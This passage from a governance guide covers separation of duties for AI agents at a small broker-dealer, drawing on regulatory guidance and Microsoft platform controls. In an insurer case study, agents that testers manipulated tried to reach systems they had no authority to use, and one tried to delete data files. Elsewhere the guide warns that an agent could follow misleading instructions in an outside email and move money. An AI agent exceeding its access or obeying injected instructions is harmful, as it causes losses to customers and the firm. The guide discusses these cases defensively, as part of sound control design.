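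Separate structures can also give false comfort. A bank can point to its independent validation department even if the department has never stopped a model, and having one may discourage people from asking whether it has. In a small firm, separate reporting lines soon lead to the same person. At the example firm, the heads of operations and compliance presumably both answer to the chief executive, who can pressure them both if he or she wants the agent released.

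The agencies say they based SR 26-2 on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but they give no figures comparing reviews by separate departments with reviews by skilled colleagues. A firm's choice between the two therefore depends largely on whether it can measure how good its reviews are. If it can, it has less need to rely on reporting lines as a sign of quality.

The example firm can fairly easily measure how well someone reviews customer replies. It has 400 drafts a day and can plant known errors among them to see how many a reviewer finds. If a colleague from operations finds nine in ten and the head of compliance finds four in ten, the colleague is the better reviewer of routine replies, despite sharing a manager with the analyst. With wires, the main danger is deliberate theft, which may happen once in ten years or never. The firm can't learn from tests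 on ordinary work whether a reviewer would stand up to a dishonest manager, so the argument for separate reporting lines is much stronger for wires.

A firm can also get some evidence of a reviewer's standing by looking up how many objections the reviewer raised in the past year and what happened to each one. If the head of operations overruled all of them, the reviewer lacked standing, whatever their title. A year without objections is harder to interpret, since the builds may have been good or the reviewer may have given up.

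A firm can sometimes combine the two kinds of reviewer. SR 11-7 allowed for this by letting developers do part of the validation. At the example firm, a skilled colleague could run the tests, and the head of compliance could choose some of the test cases, question the results and decide on the release. This would fail if she could not tell a good test from a poor one. She would need some training on the platform, though probably much less than to test the agent herself.

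### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the United Kingdom, expects a bank's validation function to work independently of a model's developers and owners, and to have enough standing and access to the board to challenge them. Independent validation is one of the five model risk principles the PRA published in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

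The PRA's definition of a model is also wider than the American one, because it includes models with qualitative output. An agent that classifies complaints or drafts letters might count as a model at a British bank but not at an American one. A bank that uses an agent in both countries might find it simplest to apply the British standard in both, since SR 26-2 does not prevent a bank from separating its validators from its developers.

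In December 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published an information paper on how a group of banks managed AI. The banks required independent validation or review before they released higher-risk AI systems. For lower-risk systems, most used peer review, in which colleagues check the work. MAS presented these as good practices rather than new requirements. In November 2025, it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents as well as older systems.

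The approach in the MAS paper would suit the example firm fairly well. A colleague of the analyst could review changes to the replies about statement dates, while someone outside operations reviewed any change to the way the agent prepares wires. The firm would have to sort changes by their effect, not their size, because changing one word in the agent's instructions could alter which account it treats as the customer's.

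### The FSB's final practices

Unlike SR 26-2, the Financial Stability Board's final report of 15 October 2026 deals directly with agents. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the report's 12 practices. Four cover organisation-wide governance, and eight cover managing AI from first assessment onwards. The tenth practice calls for human supervision proportionate to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. All 12 are voluntary, and the FSB accepts that smaller organisations and lower-risk uses may need less.

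The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after consulting on the June draft. According to CNA, the FSB cited the comments it had received, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The final text calls for approval triggers and describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. At the example firm, a wire to a new account would need closer oversight than a reply about office hours.

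The FSB's decision to drop the phrase "synthetic employees" also matters for independent review, because a firm that thinks of its agent as an employee may count it as one of the two people in a two-person control. The FSB replaced the phrase with a warning about how agents interpret their goals, and that warning is a reason to test an agent on unusual requests, including ones that a sensible new employee would question.

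In one of the report's case studies, DIGIT describes how a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files. This behaviour appeared only when a tester set out to provoke it, so someone reading the agent's everyday work might never have seen it. The case does not show how often agents behave this way, but it shows why reviewing ordinary output is not enough and supports including deliberate attempts to mislead the agent in the build review.

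The FSB's June draft gives more practical detail on who should do the checking. Under the draft, firms document who is responsible for an AI system at each stage of its life, for example in a table of duties, and train those people for the stages they cover. Each agent gets its own identifier so staff can tell which agent took an action. Firms also record the tools and data an agent used and the main steps it took. At the example firm, such a record might show that the agent answered a question about fees correctly but opened 30 customer files to do it.

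The draft advises against having a system's designers and developers monitor it, which is different from requiring monitors to have a separate reporting line. A colleague who has the same manager as the analyst but did not help to build the agent could monitor it, while the head of compliance could not if she had written some of its instructions. A small firm can meet this test more easily than a demand for separate departments, but the test gives no protection against pressure from a shared manager.

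The draft also describes forms of human oversight beyond approving individual actions. Under "human-in-command", people decide how much autonomy an agent has and set its limits. A "kill switch" lets them stop it or hand its work back to staff. "Contestability" lets customers appeal against an AI system's output, such as a refused loan. Customers can find errors that reviewers miss, because they know what they asked for. But they are a poor substitute for a reviewer, since they see an error only after it has reached them and may not recognise it.

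In the draft, "AI-in-the-loop" means that AI helps people monitor a system, for instance by sending them alerts. The FSB expects firms to need more of this as they adopt more AI, but adds that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the active monitoring. If the example firm used a second AI model to screen the 400 drafts, it would still need to name a person accountable for the result.

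Where a supplier will not provide enough information about its AI, the draft suggests compensating controls, or substitute safeguards. The firm can test more before release, begin with low-risk uses, or oversee the system more closely for a time. If no combination of controls brings the risk down to an acceptable level, the firm may decide not to use the product. Closer oversight is demanding for a firm on a low-code platform because it takes staff time that the firm was hoping to save.

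The FSB cannot impose these practices on firms, but national supervisors may adopt them. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a commentary on the draft, the law firm Skadden considers the practices likely to influence supervision. It recommends that firms compare their own governance with the FSB's list and keep a central inventory of their AI systems. An inventory is a sensible first step for the example firm, because independent reviewers cannot review an agent that only its maker knows about.

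For a broker-dealer, IOSCO's toolkit for securities regulators may be a better guide to an examination than any guidance written for banks. An examiner could use its four levels of human involvement to ask which actions the agent takes alone and who can stop the others. For wires, the example firm should be able to name an approver and produce a record of that person's decisions. If the firm named only "the operations team", the examiner could not tell whether the analyst approves wires that their own agent prepared.

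### Authorities' own use of AI

Financial authorities also use AI, and they tend to describe their checks on it in general terms. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has described a tool called Athena that helps its staff search and analyse supervisory documents. Its officials have said that AI supports supervisors and that people remain responsible for the judgements. But a supervisor who relies on a search tool may not notice when it misses an important document, so someone has to test the tool separately for such omissions.

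A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets requirements for the use of AI by federal agencies, including independent regulators such as the SEC. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its likely effects, have the assessment independently reviewed within the agency, and provide for human oversight.

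Much supervisory work might fall below that threshold. A tool that sets the order in which an examiner reads a broker-dealer's letters does not decide whether the firm broke a rule, so an agency could reasonably treat it as lower-impact. The order could still affect the outcome if the examiner never reached the last letters. The example firm faces the same problem if it uses AI to choose which of the 400 daily drafts its reviewer reads.

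## Assigning roles and finding conflicts, including in small teams

The rules and guidance leave most decisions about roles to the firm, which therefore has to find out for itself who could both carry out a task and approve it. It can do this in five steps:

1. List the firm's agents.
2. Rank them by the harm they could do.
3. List the steps in each agent's life, from request to retirement.
4. Name everyone who can perform each step.
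5. Mark the pairs of steps that no one person may hold.

Firms that build agents on Microsoft's platforms can use templates and scripts from the FSI Agent Governance Framework. Its *Legal Disclaimer* (2026) states that they are for information only and do not guarantee compliance. A practitioner, not a regulator, wrote the framework, so following it does not by itself satisfy any rule.

### Listing the agents and ranking them by harm

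Employees can build agents on several platforms with separate records, so listing them all takes work. According to the FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Unified Agent Governance*, this fragmentation leaves firms without a single reliable inventory, even across Microsoft's own tools. A data-protection policy in Power Platform, Microsoft's low-code suite, does not apply to agents built with Microsoft's Agent Builder.

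The firm can start by asking employees what they have built, but this misses agents whose makers have left or would rather not mention them. It can also work backwards from the systems where an agent could do harm, which at the example firm are the customer database and the bank's payment portal. Someone lists every login that can reach these systems and traces each non-human one to an agent. This still misses an agent that runs on an employee's own login, because its actions look like the employee's. If an employee's login opens 300 customer files in ten minutes, that is a good clue that an agent is using it.

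For each agent, the list should give the makers, the owner, the logins it uses, and what it can read, change or send. Some agents may have no owner. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Agent Governance Framework* calls these "orphaned agents" and warns that nobody is accountable when they fail. The firm should give each one an owner or switch it off before going further, because somebody has to act on the findings of the later steps.

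To rank its agents, a firm can adapt the scorecard in the FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Zones and Tiers*. An agent gets zero, one or two points for each of six factors: the sensitivity of its data, its number of users, the damage a failure would do, its exposure to outsiders, the regulations that apply, and the systems that supply its data. An agent with up to two points counts as personal, one with three to six as a team agent, and one with seven or more as an enterprise agent. The example firm's agent gets at least 10 of the 12 points. It loses one because only a small team uses it, and perhaps another because FINRA's supervision rule is the main regulation that applies.

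However, a total score can hide a single serious danger. Suppose a finance employee builds an agent that pays the firm's suppliers. It gets two points for financial damage, two for its link to a financial system and one for internal data. It gets none for the other factors because it has one user and doesn't deal with customers. With five points, it counts as a team agent, even though it could empty the firm's account.

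The framework guards against this with automatic triggers. An agent goes to the enterprise level, whatever its score, if it handles customers' personal data or financial transactions, takes part in lending decisions, or deals with customers directly. A small firm with a few agents could probably skip the scorecard and use only the triggers.

The triggers are coarse, though. They put an agent that tells customers when their statements will arrive at the same top level as one that prepares wires. Within that level, the firm should ask whether an agent can move money and whether anyone can undo its mistakes. The firm can correct a wrong statement date with a second email, but it may never recover money wired to the wrong account.

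### Listing the steps and who can perform them

The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *RACI Matrix*, a chart of who does each task and who answers for it, includes an example workflow. An employee requests an agent on day 1. A governance lead classifies it, a manager approves the request, and compliance and security staff examine it. For an enterprise agent, a committee makes the final decision on day 10. A developer then builds the agent, other staff test it, and the governance lead signs it off on day 12 of the build-and-test phase. After release, the owner monitors it daily.

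The sequence covers creation, implementation, operation and incidents but not retirement, so a firm that copies it should add a retirement phase. If the analyst leaves and nobody closes the agent's service account, the agent may keep preparing wires under instructions that no one maintains.

For its own agent, the example firm needs to cover requesting the agent, building it and making any later changes, reviewing the build, approving releases, publishing, administering the platform, reviewing output, approving wires, reconciling with the bank's records, and retiring the agent. Reconciliation happens outside the agent, but it is on the list because a thief would need to control it to hide a false payment.

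Next to each step, the firm lists everyone who can perform it. These names should come from the systems' permission lists, since an organisation chart shows only who is supposed to do the work. An IT manager who never approves wires may still be able to reset the approver's password and log in as the approver. The list should also include deputies, because separating the analyst from the approver does little good if the analyst covers for the approver on Fridays.

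Several people, including the maker, should have the power to stop an agent. The firm does not need to separate this power, because an unnecessary stop usually causes a few hours' delay, while a late one could cost a customer their savings. Restarting the agent, however, should require the owner's consent.

### The FSI role matrix and its three levels

The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Control 2.8* contains a matrix of five roles with one power each. A developer creates and edits agents, a reviewer reviews them, an approver approves them, a release manager deploys them, and a platform administrator configures the platform. The agent's level determines how far the firm must keep these roles apart.

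| Level | Typical agent | Who approves it | Who must be different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | An employee's own research assistant | Its creator | Nobody |
| Team | An internal help desk | A manager or department head | Creator and approver |
| Enterprise | A customer-service chatbot or a payments agent | A governance committee, with legal review | Creator, reviewer, approver and deployer |

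A personal agent can go without a separate maker, owner and reviewer only while its use stays personal. If the analyst's private drafting tool starts to produce letters for customers, it has moved up two levels, even if nobody has edited it.

The matrix has no owner role, but the FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Administrator Role Catalog* lists an agent owner, separate from the author, who looks after an agent's lifecycle, configuration and compliance. A firm should be careful about what "configuration" covers, because an owner who rewrites the agent's instructions is also a maker.

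Control 2.8 also still cites OCC Bulletin 2011-12, the OCC's version of SR 11-7, as a reason to separate development from validation, although the agencies rescinded that guidance in April 2026. *Zones and Tiers* already cites the replacement. Because the replacement excludes AI agents, a firm that copied the old citation into its procedures would be claiming a regulatory basis that no longer exists.

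Some of the FSI Agent Governance Framework's legal claims were too strong from the start. According to the December 2025 version of its *Control 2.8*, regulatory frameworks require that no one person can initiate, approve and deploy an agent without independent review. No rule that binds the example firm contains that requirement in those terms. The matrix is useful as a design, but the firm should take its legal duties from the rules.

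Staffing is the other difficulty. At the enterprise level, every change needs four people, and the December 2025 version also called for two approvers, which makes five. The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Executive Summary* estimates that governance takes the equivalent of one to two full-time employees, spread over a governance lead, a platform administrator and a compliance analyst. That is equivalent to a quarter to half of the example firm's operations team. The *RACI Matrix* allows smaller institutions to combine roles if they keep duties adequately separated for critical controls, but the institutions must decide for themselves which combinations are safe.

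### Marking the pairs that conflict

Accountants have long had a way to choose which duties to separate. Staff guidance for auditors of small public companies from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB (2009), describes four duties that a company should give to different people: authorising transactions, recording them, reconciling the records, and holding the assets. A person with two of these duties may be able to steal assets and hide the loss. For an AI agent, the firm has to add building, reviewing and releasing the agent to the list, because whoever controls its instructions may also control the transactions.

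The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Conflict Rules Configuration* lists 14 ready-made pairs of conflicting roles, each rated by severity. The most serious include pairs that would let an agent's developer approve releases, or let one person both write and approve a data-protection policy and so exempt their own agent from it. The configuration also advises firms to allow documented exceptions to most rules, which suits a small firm. Some pairs, such as platform administrator and ordinary user, make sense only where employees have separate accounts for administration.

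The example firm needs a shorter table. Its contents depend on what the agent can do, because a second person is more useful where the agent can send money out of the firm.

| Duties one person would hold | What that person could do | Agent that only drafts replies | Agent that prepares wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the agent and approve its release | Put an untested or dishonest change into use | Barred | Barred |
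| Build the agent and review the build | Overlook the faults in their own design | Barred | Barred |
| Build the agent and administer the platform | Give themselves any other role | Barred | Barred |
| Build the agent and publish it | Publish a version that nobody approved | Allowed, with a log of versions | Barred |
| Build the agent and review its outputs | Miss or hide the effects of their own mistakes | Allowed for proofreading only | Barred |
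| Own the agent and approve its release | Release it early to meet their own deadline | Allowed | Barred |
| Build the agent and approve its wires | Steal without an accomplice | Does not arise | Barred |
| Approve wires and reconcile the bank account | Approve a false payment and conceal it | Does not arise | Barred |
| Approve a release and publish it | Little, if they cannot edit the agent | Allowed | Allowed |

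The framework also bars the last pair, but a short-staffed firm loses little protection by allowing it. An approver who cannot edit the agent can publish only what the maker has built. The approver could publish before the reviewer has finished, but an approver without publishing rights could also approve the release too early. Combining the roles of maker and platform administrator is much worse, because someone with both roles can undo every other separation in the table.

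An agent that handles both replies and wires belongs in the stricter column. The example firm's agent uses one set of instructions for both, so editing them to change the wording of a letter might also change how the agent reads a payment request.

Software can look for people who hold two conflicting roles, but the firm should check which pairs of roles it covers. The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *PowerShell Setup* includes a script that searches for people in two conflicting user groups. Keeping creator, reviewer, approver and deployer apart requires testing six pairs, and the script tests four of them. It also tests whether a developer is a platform administrator. It does not test whether a developer is also a reviewer, so if the analyst belonged to both groups and no others, the script would report no violations. The script also treats a missing group as empty, so a misspelt group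 name could hide a conflict unless someone runs the framework's separate check that the groups exist.

The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Troubleshooting* also lists the lack of conflict checks across platforms as a limitation. At the example firm, the script would not cover the analyst's login at the bank's payment portal. A 40-person firm may do better with a spreadsheet that has one row per person and one column per step, filled in from the permission lists of every system involved.

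### Agents as holders of permissions

Agents also hold permissions, which a check that covers only employees will miss. The framework's script, for example, counts only human users. Control 2.8 notes that checks based on user groups may not apply to service accounts, which can log in without belonging to a group. It recommends that firms record each service account's permissions separately, review them every quarter, and grant only those the agent needs, never full administrator rights.

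Sometimes an agent has no account of its own and uses its maker's access. If an analyst builds an agent and connects it to the customer database with a personal login, everyone who uses the agent may get the analyst's access. A colleague not allowed to open customer files could then get a customer's balance by asking the agent, and the database would record the analyst as the person who looked it up.

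A service account avoids that problem, but it can accumulate permissions as the agent takes on more tasks. After a year, the example firm's agent might be able to read customers' bank details, change them, prepare a wire and send the confirmation. The firm would have had a good reason for granting each permission, but it would never give all four to one clerk.

CloudEagle, a software vendor, says that one agent can hold the permissions to initiate, authorise and execute the same transaction. NHI Management Group, which runs training courses on non-human logins, gives the example of an agent that drafts a purchase order, triggers its approval and updates the record. Both organisations have something to sell, and neither shows how often firms make this mistake. But a firm can check its own agents for this problem fairly quickly.

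The check has to count an agent's permissions as belonging to everyone who can change that agent. Let R(p) be the set of things that person p can do with their own logins, and let a₁ to aₙ be the agents that p can change. The person's effective permissions, E(p), are then:

E(p) = R(p) ∪ R(a₁) ∪ … ∪ R(aₙ)

The symbol ∪ means the sets are combined. If E(p) contains both halves of a barred pair, the firm has a conflict, even if p has never used the permissions.

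Suppose an analyst cannot approve wires but can edit the agent that prepares them. A colleague builds a second agent that automatically approves wires below $1,000, and lets the analyst edit it as holiday cover. The analyst can now have one agent prepare a $999 wire and the other approve it, even though each agent does only half of the job and the analyst's own permissions look harmless.

The firm should also make sure no single agent can perform both tasks in a barred pair, even if everyone who can edit the agent is honest, because an agent may follow misleading instructions in a message from outside. If it can both change a customer's bank details and send a wire, an outsider might be able to steal the money with a well-written email.

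### Options for a four-person team

This example assumes the operations team consists of its head, the analyst, a senior associate and a junior associate. If they tried to follow the framework's enterprise rules without help from outside the team, every change would occupy all four of them, and any absence would stop the work. The other three would also report to the head. FINRA's small-firm exception does not help, because the firm employs other people who could supervise the analyst.

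The firm therefore needs help from outside the team or some compensating controls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, also writes their standards for internal control. If managers have too few staff to separate duties, GAO's 2024 draft, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, requires them to design alternatives. They should consider controls that prevent a loss before controls that detect one. The final version, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), keeps the emphasis on prevention. These standards do not bind a broker-dealer, but their reasoning applies equally well to its wire transfers.

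The table compares five options, assuming that the agent prepares 15 wires a day and that a proper check of each takes four minutes.

| Option | Cost | Protection against theft | Protection against mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from another department | An hour a day for wires | Strong | Good if the reviewer knows the work |
| Reciprocal review between two makers | Perhaps half an hour per change | Weak | Good for the build |
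| Outside reviewer | A fee, and access to the firm's systems | Some for the build, little for daily wires | Good for the build |
| Later review by the owner's superior | About half an hour a week | Some deterrence | Finds them late |
| Narrower agent | More manual work | Strong if the maker cannot lift the limits | Reduces the damage |

The finance manager, who works in another department, could approve wires. She does not report to the head of operations and cannot edit the agent, so to steal money, the analyst would need her as an accomplice. But she may be slow to recognise an odd request from a customer she has never dealt with. If she sees only the agent's summary, she will approve any mistakes in it, so the firm has to show her the customer's original message. This arrangement is most likely to fail at the end of the quarter, on a day when her own work is late and 15 wires are waiting.

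**Reciprocal review.** If the senior associate also learns to build agents, the two makers can review each other's work. Each knows the platform well enough to notice an unnecessary connector or a badly worded instruction. But both have a reason to be lenient, because each regularly needs the other's approval. Separation cannot rule out collusion, as GAO's draft recognises, and two colleagues who approve each other's work are well placed to collude. The firm could reasonably use reciprocal review for an agent that drafts replies, but not for one that prepares wire transfers.

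Reciprocal review also requires a rule, applied to each agent separately, that nobody may approve an agent they have built or changed. The framework's script reports a violation whenever someone belongs to both the developers' and the approvers' groups, whichever agents they work on. The workflow in the FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Portal Walkthrough* likewise rejects requests from anyone in the approvers' group. The December 2025 workflow suits a small team better because it removes the requester from the list of possible approvers and, if nobody is left, escalates the decision and logs an exception.

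According to the PCAOB, small companies can use outsiders to divide incompatible duties without hiring more full-time staff. A consultant could test the example firm's agent before its first release and again after major changes. The consultant doesn't report to anyone in operations and may have seen the same faults at other firms. But the test covers only one version of the agent, which the analyst could change afterward. The head of compliance should hire and brief the consultant, so that the analyst doesn't choose the reviewer or decide what gets reviewed. Occasional tests can't replace daily checks of wires or the principal's review of correspondence.

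**A later review by the owner's superior.** The PCAOB also accepts that managers in small companies may make up for a lack of separated duties by reviewing transactions and reconciliations themselves. In its example, one employee at an office-equipment supplier controls both a locked storeroom and its records. A purchasing manager spot-checks the stock against the general ledger, the company's main accounting record, which the software prevents the storeroom employee from changing. Without this restriction, the employee could take a part and adjust both sets of records to match, and the check would miss the theft.

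At the example firm, the chief executive could review a list of wires that comes directly from the bank. A list from the agent would be much weaker evidence, because the analyst could instruct the agent to leave a payment out. The review should also be prompt. Under GAO's draft, the value of a detective control depends on how quickly someone corrects the problem, and managers who cannot prevent a loss should speed up their detection. A monthly review would cover 315 wires over 21 working days, and a thief might have had weeks to move the money. The review also would not detect theft by the chief executive.

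**A narrower agent.** The firm could cap the size of wires or restrict them to accounts that another employee has already verified. It could also keep the agent out of the bank's portal and have an employee enter each payment by hand. Entering 15 wires a day at three minutes each would take 45 minutes and introduce some typing errors. The limits protect against theft only if the analyst cannot change them, so the firm would have to set them at the bank or in a system that someone else administers. They also tend to weaken over time, because each urgent payment above the cap gives people a reason to raise it.

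The firm could also split its agent into one that drafts replies and one that prepares wires. The lighter rules in the conflict table would then apply to most changes, and the people outside operations would need to look only at the wire agent. This works only if the agents have separate logins and the reply agent has no access to payments.

The best first step is to narrow the agent's scope, because that leaves every reviewer with less to check. For wires, the firm should then add an approver from finance and a later review by the chief executive. For replies, a colleague in operations is enough for most changes.

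### The example firm's roles before and after

The firm splits its agent, restricts wires to verified accounts and reassigns the work. The chart applies to the wire agent, except for the line on replies.

| Step | Before | After | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and own the agent | Analyst requests it; nobody is named as owner | Head of operations | None |
| Build and change it | Analyst | Analyst | None |
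| Review the build | Analyst | Senior associate | Reports to the agent's owner |
| Approve a release | Analyst | Head of compliance | None |
| Publish it | Analyst | IT manager | Also administers the platform |
| Administer the platform | IT manager | IT manager | Can give themselves any role |
| Review replies | Analyst | Junior associate, under the head of operations | The head of operations also owns the agent |
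| Approve wires | Analyst | Finance manager | None |
| Reconcile with the bank | Analyst | Finance assistant | Reports to the finance manager |
| Retire the agent | Nobody is named | Head of operations decides; IT manager closes its logins | None |

The analyst now performs one step instead of eight, but conflicts remain. The senior associate may hesitate to delay a release that the head of operations wants. The head of compliance should therefore receive the full test results, including failures, and hear objections directly. She should also reread some of the replies the junior associate has passed, since the head of operations has an interest in showing that the agent works well.

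The IT manager's access is harder to limit, because somebody has to administer the platform and that person can usually grant permissions. The firm could send the head of compliance a record of every permission change, provided the IT manager cannot edit that record. Alternatively, an outside IT company could hold the administrator's login and allow its use only when the firm has a reason.

In finance, the assistant may be reluctant to question a payment that the finance manager approved. The chief executive looks at the bank's own list each week, which gives the firm another chance to notice the payment.

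The chart also needs to name deputies. If the finance manager is away, the head of compliance can approve wires, and if both are away, the chief executive can. The analyst should not be anyone's deputy for this, however urgent the payment.

The firm should record each remaining conflict with the reason for accepting it, the compensating control and the name of the person who approved it. The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Verification & Testing* also gives such exceptions an expiry date. The firm then has to decide whether it still needs the exception, for example after it has hired a second finance manager or the senior associate has moved to another department.

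## Environments, environment roles and maker policies

The example firm's role chart gives the analyst only one step, building the wire agent, but the firm has to enforce that limit in software to keep the analyst from doing the other steps. On Microsoft's Power Platform, which includes Copilot Studio, it can use environments, environment roles and maker policies. An environment is a separate space with its own data, users and permissions. An environment role is a set of permissions that a user can be given in one environment. A maker policy is an administrator's rule on what makers may connect to, share or publish.

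### Development, test and production

Every Copilot Studio agent belongs to an environment. According to Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy*, the environment determines where the agent's data lives, who can edit the agent and which connectors it may use. Firms commonly keep three environments. The maker builds the agent in development, a reviewer tries it in test, and staff or customers use it in production.

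With only one environment, the analyst would work on the same copy of the agent that handles customers' money, and a change published at 11:00 could alter a wire the agent prepares at 11:05. With three environments, the analyst can break the development copy as often as necessary, and the reviewer can test a version that doesn't change halfway through the test. Microsoft advises firms to require a review before each move towards production. These moves usually happen through a release pipeline, which is software that copies an agent from one environment to the next.

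Separate environments also keep practice data away from real data. According to Microsoft's overview for administrators, *Power Platform environment*, an app in the test environment can connect only to the test database. This restriction protects only the databases inside the platform. If the analyst connects the development copy to the bank's live payment portal, the copy can prepare a real wire transfer. To prevent this, the firm needs a practice login at the bank or has to leave that connector out until production.

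### The default environment

Microsoft creates one default environment for each tenant, which is a company's own account with Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Power Platform environments overview*, every new user automatically becomes a maker there, but not an administrator. So all 40 employees of the example firm can build agents in the default environment, whatever role the chart assigns them. They can also use any connector unless an administrator has set a policy, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*.

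Microsoft recommends keeping the default environment for personal productivity, limiting how widely makers can share what they build there, and blocking new connectors until an administrator has reviewed them. But administrators cannot block some connectors, including the Outlook connector, which lets makers send and delete email in any mailbox they can access. The junior associate could use it to build a second reply agent that writes to customers, and no reviewer would know it existed.

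The firm can close this gap at its mail server. Email that an app or automated workflow sends through the Outlook connector carries a hidden label, and a server rule can block labelled messages to outside recipients. The label often identifies the environment, so the firm can exempt the one that holds its approved reply agent. The firm should test whether the rule also applies to mail that an agent sends directly, because Microsoft describes the label only for apps and workflows.

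According to an older Microsoft post, licensed users can also create their own environments unless a tenant setting reserves this for administrators. The example firm should switch that setting on, because whoever creates an environment normally administers it.

### What each environment role allows

Microsoft calls environment roles "security roles" and supplies a set of them ready-made. The table covers the four that matter most for agents.

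| Role | What the holder can do | What the holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic User | Run apps and agents that a maker has shared | Build them |
| Environment Maker | Create apps, workflows, connections and agents, and share them | Read the environment's database through this role, or assign roles |
| System Customizer | Create database tables, and edit other people's agents | Create, change or assign roles |
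| System Administrator | Everything in that environment, including assigning roles | Act in another environment without a role there |

Microsoft's limit on an Environment Maker's access to data covers only the data in the environment. A maker who can already open customer files in another system can connect an agent to that system and read the files through the agent.

System Customizer is the role a firm is most likely to overlook. Microsoft's *Share custom AI agents with users in your organization* (March 2025) states that people with this role can view and edit custom agents in the environment. If the example firm gave the role to a contractor who needed to add one database table, the contractor could also rewrite the wire agent and would belong on the agent's list of makers.

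In the April 2024 version of Microsoft's *Configure user security in an environment*, System Customizer was the role for people who needed to create or update security roles. According to the current documentation, people with this role can do neither. A firm should therefore check each role's permissions with a test account rather than rely on old training notes.

None of the ready-made roles is for a reviewer or an approver. Copilot Studio also grants editing and publishing together, so no ready-made role lets the analyst edit an agent in production while someone else keeps the power to publish it. The firm therefore has to keep the analyst out of production, as the FSI Agent Governance Framework recommends in *Control 1.1*. Under that control, a small group of publishers holds the Environment Maker role in production, platform administrators are System Administrators, and everyone else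 is a Basic User. The publishers can still edit the live agent, so someone needs to compare what they publish with what the approver accepted.

### Data policies

Environment roles determine who may build agents, and maker policies limit what they may build. Each policy blocks one kind of action but leaves a related one open.

| Maker policy | Act it prevents | Act it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data policy | Publishing an agent that uses a blocked connector or a forbidden combination | Misusing a permitted connector |
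| Sharing limit | Making a colleague a second editor, or giving the agent to the whole firm | Using access that a maker granted earlier |
| Publishing control | Releasing an agent on a barred channel, such as WhatsApp | Releasing an unreviewed version on a permitted channel |
| Environment routing | Starting a new agent in the default environment | Building a risky agent in a personal environment |
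| Block on maker's credentials | Lending the maker's access to everyone who uses the agent | Using a user's access in ways the user did not intend |

An administrator writes a data policy by sorting connectors into groups called Business, Non-business and Blocked. An agent cannot use a blocked connector or combine connectors from different groups. Suppose the example firm puts the connector for its customer database in the Business group and the one for a public file-sharing site in the Non-business group. The analyst can build an agent that reads the database or one that uploads documents to the site, but not one that does both.

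The platform checks agents against the policy in real time and disables the Publish button for any agent that violates it. Microsoft has enforced data policies for every tenant since early 2025 and no longer supports exemptions for individual agents. A new policy may stop a working agent from running, so the firm should try the policy in its test environment first.

A data policy can also block agents that answer people who have not signed in, requests to outside web addresses, and event triggers, which start an agent without a person asking. Blocking triggers also stops makers from running automated evaluations under an authenticated account, so the firm may lose a convenient way to test its agents. The reply agent needs a trigger because it starts work when a customer's message arrives, so the firm could block triggers in the default environment and allow them where that agent runs.

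An administrator can also restrict some connectors without blocking them. Microsoft's data policies can allow some addresses and deny others for web requests and for the SharePoint sites and public websites an agent draws on. These filters don't limit payment amounts, so if the firm allows the payment connector, a wire for $50,000 can pass as readily as one for $5,000. The firm has to set limits at the bank on amounts and receiving accounts.

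### Limits on sharing and publishing

A maker can share a Copilot Studio agent with a colleague as an Editor, who can edit, configure, share and publish it, or as a Viewer, who can only chat with it. Administrators can stop makers from granting either permission, forbid sharing with groups and cap the number of viewers. At the example firm, a ban on new Editors in the development environment would keep the senior associate from reviewing their own work, because the analyst could not ask them to help with the instructions.

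According to Microsoft, these limits cover only agents that require users to sign in, and they do not remove access that someone already has. If the senior associate became an Editor before the ban, they remain one, so the firm has to find and remove existing Editors by hand. The limits work only in Managed Environments, which have extra administrative controls, and Microsoft still labelled the limits a preview feature in May 2026. Each permission has its own switch, so if an administrator turns off only Viewer access, makers can still appoint Editors.

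Neither permission suits a build reviewer, who needs to read an agent's instructions but should not be able to change them. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) released another permission, Agent Viewer, for agents that run on its newest Copilot software. It lets a colleague see only the agent's analytics and evaluations, so a reviewer could see the test scores but not the line with the wrong wire fee. The firm can instead make the reviewer an Editor of the test copy alone, provided that it releases the maker's version, not one the reviewer may have altered.

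Publishing controls restrict the channels through which people reach an agent, such as Teams, a website or WhatsApp. An administrator can block a channel in a data policy or with a newer rule called Agent access channels, which was in preview when Pentyala (2026), a blogger on Microsoft's business software, tested it. The Facebook and WhatsApp options on his sample agent were greyed out, while Slack, email and several others stayed available. He reports that the rule also cuts off agents already published on a blocked channel and that makers cannot get around it with code.

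Another preview control lets administrators choose how users must sign in to agents. According to Microsoft, a published agent that doesn't meet a new requirement stops responding until someone corrects its settings. This makes the control stronger than a sharing limit, but changing it could leave customers without answers.

If the firm allows a website as a channel, an Editor can publish an untested change there in seconds. To prevent this, someone else must approve each release. Microsoft's training slides on managing agents include approval by an IT administrator before publication.

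### Routing makers to their own environments

Environment routing gives each maker a personal developer environment and takes them there instead of to the default environment when they open Copilot Studio. Microsoft describes the personal environment as a place where makers can build without others accessing their apps or data. Microsoft's IT department adopted routing for the company's employees, and Microsoft reports that each app then had a clear owner because it was in a named person's environment.

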